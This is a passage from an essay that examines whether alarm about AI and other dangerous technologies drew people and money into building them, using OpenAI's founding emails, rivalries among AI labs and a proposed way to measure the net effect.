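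The FBI's investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters made this worry hard to dismiss. In 2010 the FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence institute in Maryland had sent them. The National Academies reviewed the laboratory evidence in 2011 and found it consistent with that conclusion. But they also found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from, and that the Justice Department had overstated how strong the scientific evidence was. The FBI had other evidence as well, but it was never tested at trial because the scientist died before prosecutors could bring charges.

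If the FBI was right, a person whose job was protection caused the attack that led to a fortyfold expansion of protective work. But he can't have been drawn into the work by the alarm of 2001, since the institute had existed since 1969. The case is evidence that protective research can carry its own danger, but it is weak evidence on whether frightened people choose to build weapons. It also shows how one person with the right access could undo the work of hundreds of colleagues, which is why *k*, the amount of protective work needed to undo one unit of dangerous work, might be enormous.

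### "More than anyone else"

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot's newsletter *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post.

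This is the best-known evidence for the third view because an AI builder names the man who warned against building AI. But Yudkowsky had been telling people that companies like Altman's might kill everyone, and the newsletter read the post as retaliation. The post could still be true, but documents from the time are better evidence than a taunt written years later.

DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010, partly fits Altman's description. Hassabis and Legg met the investor Peter Thiel through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped to organise, and Thiel became one of their first backers. In 2011 Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, even though he was building it. But Hassabis had wanted to build intelligent machines long before then, and had studied neuroscience to learn how. There's not much sign that fear gave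 him the idea.

Fear is much easier to find in OpenAI's early documents. In 2014 Elon Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon". Early in 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. That May he emailed Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI" and thought they could get many of the "top ~50" people to join.

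Those lines contain the first four steps of the argument, including the plan to recruit talent. They are weaker evidence of what Altman felt. He was writing to Musk, a rich man whose fears were public, and someone who wanted to build AI for money or glory might have sent the same email. Either way, fear was useful for getting Musk's support.

Altman planned to attract researchers with more than fear. He suggested start-up-like pay, with the technology belonging to the world through a nonprofit. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' contracts would mention this, according to emails that OpenAI later published. The following January, Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, thought that sharing the science was worthwhile in the short term partly because it helped recruitment.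 This fits Stern's finding that scientists will give up salary for the freedom to publish. Some talented people may have joined OpenAI for that freedom and cared little about its founders' fears.

Hassabis warned Musk that same month that OpenAI's open approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world, in an email also reprinted by Internal Tech Emails. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. He feared that Hassabis could use AGI to create a dictatorship. Both men continued their work despite these concerns.

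The founders also came to fear one another. In a 2017 email that later came out in a lawsuit, Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, so it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become the dictator (*OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*). Musk left the board in 2018. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic because they wanted to put safety first. The company describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. In 2023 Musk started another company, xAI. Hagy (2023) reported that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and that this was why they were racing each other to build a safe version.

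So people who distrusted the existing builders started three new companies in eight years, which is the strongest evidence for the third view. But the founders also quarrelled about control and money, and most technology companies are started by people who think they can do better than their old employer. The founders may sometimes have described a rivalry as fear because that sounded more respectable.

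Even in private documents, it can be impossible to tell a fear of reckless competitors from a desire for fewer competitors. Willison quotes an October 2022 email in which Altman told his board that an approach they were considering would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded. Someone with either motive would want those effects.

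The people building AI have kept raising the alarm. In 2025 Altman again compared his work to the Manhattan Project, this time recalling scientists who look at what they have made and ask what they have done. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that "humanity needs to wake up". After someone threw a firebomb at Altman's house that April, Altman called the public's fear justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". That same month, an OpenAI executive told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that OpenAI's positive message would win. People at these companies evidently disagree about whether fear still attracts support.

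### Would somebody have built it anyway?

Defenders of the AI companies can accept all this and still deny the last step. Google employed many of the leading researchers before OpenAI existed. Its staff were trying to improve translation when they published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Even if nobody had feared AI, Google and others would presumably have built large language models eventually.

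The timing might still have been different. OpenAI nearly did not release ChatGPT, according to a report that Willison cites, and ChatGPT's success pushed rivals to hurry. How much one company can speed things up depends on what is holding the technology back. An extra team changes little if everyone is waiting for cheaper chips, but it might bring the technology forward by years if what's missing is a good idea.

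In a February 2023 essay, Sam Altman argued that building AGI sooner could be safer. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the best case was for AGI to come soon but develop slowly. If it came later, there might be many powerful computers ready to run it, and it could improve too suddenly for anyone to adapt. He added that companies might need to coordinate to slow down at critical points. The argument is reasonable, but it suits companies that want to build AGI quickly, and those companies also buy chips, which adds to the stock of computers that could make sudden improvement possible.

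Clancy describes a more general argument for speed, from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Faster growth may raise the danger each year but shorten the period before society is rich enough to spend heavily on safety. For example, a 1% risk each year for 30 years adds up to a 26% chance of disaster, while a 1.5% risk for 15 years adds up to about 20%. Faster growth helps only if the period of danger ends sooner. If it still lasts 30 years, the 1.5% yearly risk adds up to 36%.

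People also defend the companies by pointing out that they employ many safety researchers. By Olson's count, about one in 30 staff at four of the companies focus on safety. Suppose half of the rest work on making AI more capable, and everyone is equally productive. The safety staff would then outweigh the builders only if *k* were below about 0.07, meaning that one safety researcher could undo the harm done by about 14 builders. *k* could be that low if most capabilities work is harmless. But the calculation assumes that neither group would have done the same work elsewhere, which is surely wrong for many people in both.

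It is also not always clear which group a researcher belongs to. People who worried about AI safety helped develop ways of training models on human feedback so that the models would do what people want. The same methods made ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to use. The useful and harmful techniques that von Neumann called lambs and lions seem especially hard to separate here, and counting researchers by job title would miss this overlap.

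Warnings have also produced calls for restraint. Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* reports that he later joined two Nobel-winning economists, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, in urging regulators not to let OpenAI abandon its nonprofit structure. The AI employees' letter of 2026 also called for restraint. If such efforts slow the builders or make them more careful, the alarm should get credit for that as well as blame for the companies.

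Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, then kept building it. Platformer notes that OpenAI also lobbied against a safety bill in California and for a weaker AI law in Europe. A founder who believes that a worse builder will win if he stops can call for everyone to slow down while refusing to do so first. He may be sincere, but we can learn little from his signature about whether the warning reduced the danger.

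### How to measure the net effect

Counting recruits on each side leaves out time, which matters when a protective field is trying to finish before the danger arrives. Suppose that without an alarm, 100 people would work on protection for 20 years before someone built the technology, a total of 2,000 years of work. If an alarm brings the technology forward by five years, the protective field needs a third more people, 133, to do the same amount of work. With 300 people it would do 4,500 years of work, more than twice as much. Late work may also be worth more than early work, since researchers can test ideas on real systems only once somebody has built them.

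The size of the field is easier to find out than the number of years lost. The time a second company takes to match the first understates how long everyone would have waited if the first had never existed, because the second can copy the first and knows that the thing is possible. Forecasts made before a company's founding would help only if the forecasters had not already expected somebody to found it.

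Founders' motives may be impossible to determine, but their recruits' motives are easier to study. A researcher could ask people who received offers from AI companies, including those who declined, what else they had considered. If most of the capabilities staff would otherwise have joined another AI company, the alarm moved them between companies without adding to their number. The loss is much larger if they would have gone into physics or medicine.

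A company could also run an experiment like the one with the Zambian posters. It could randomly vary whether its job advertisements mention the danger, its wish to beat less careful rivals, or only the interesting work, and compare who applies for capabilities jobs with who applies for safety jobs. If the warning mostly attracted people to safety jobs, that would count against the third view, at least for ordinary recruits. The experiment wouldn't cover the few people who start companies, who may matter more than everyone else, judging by OpenAI's emails.
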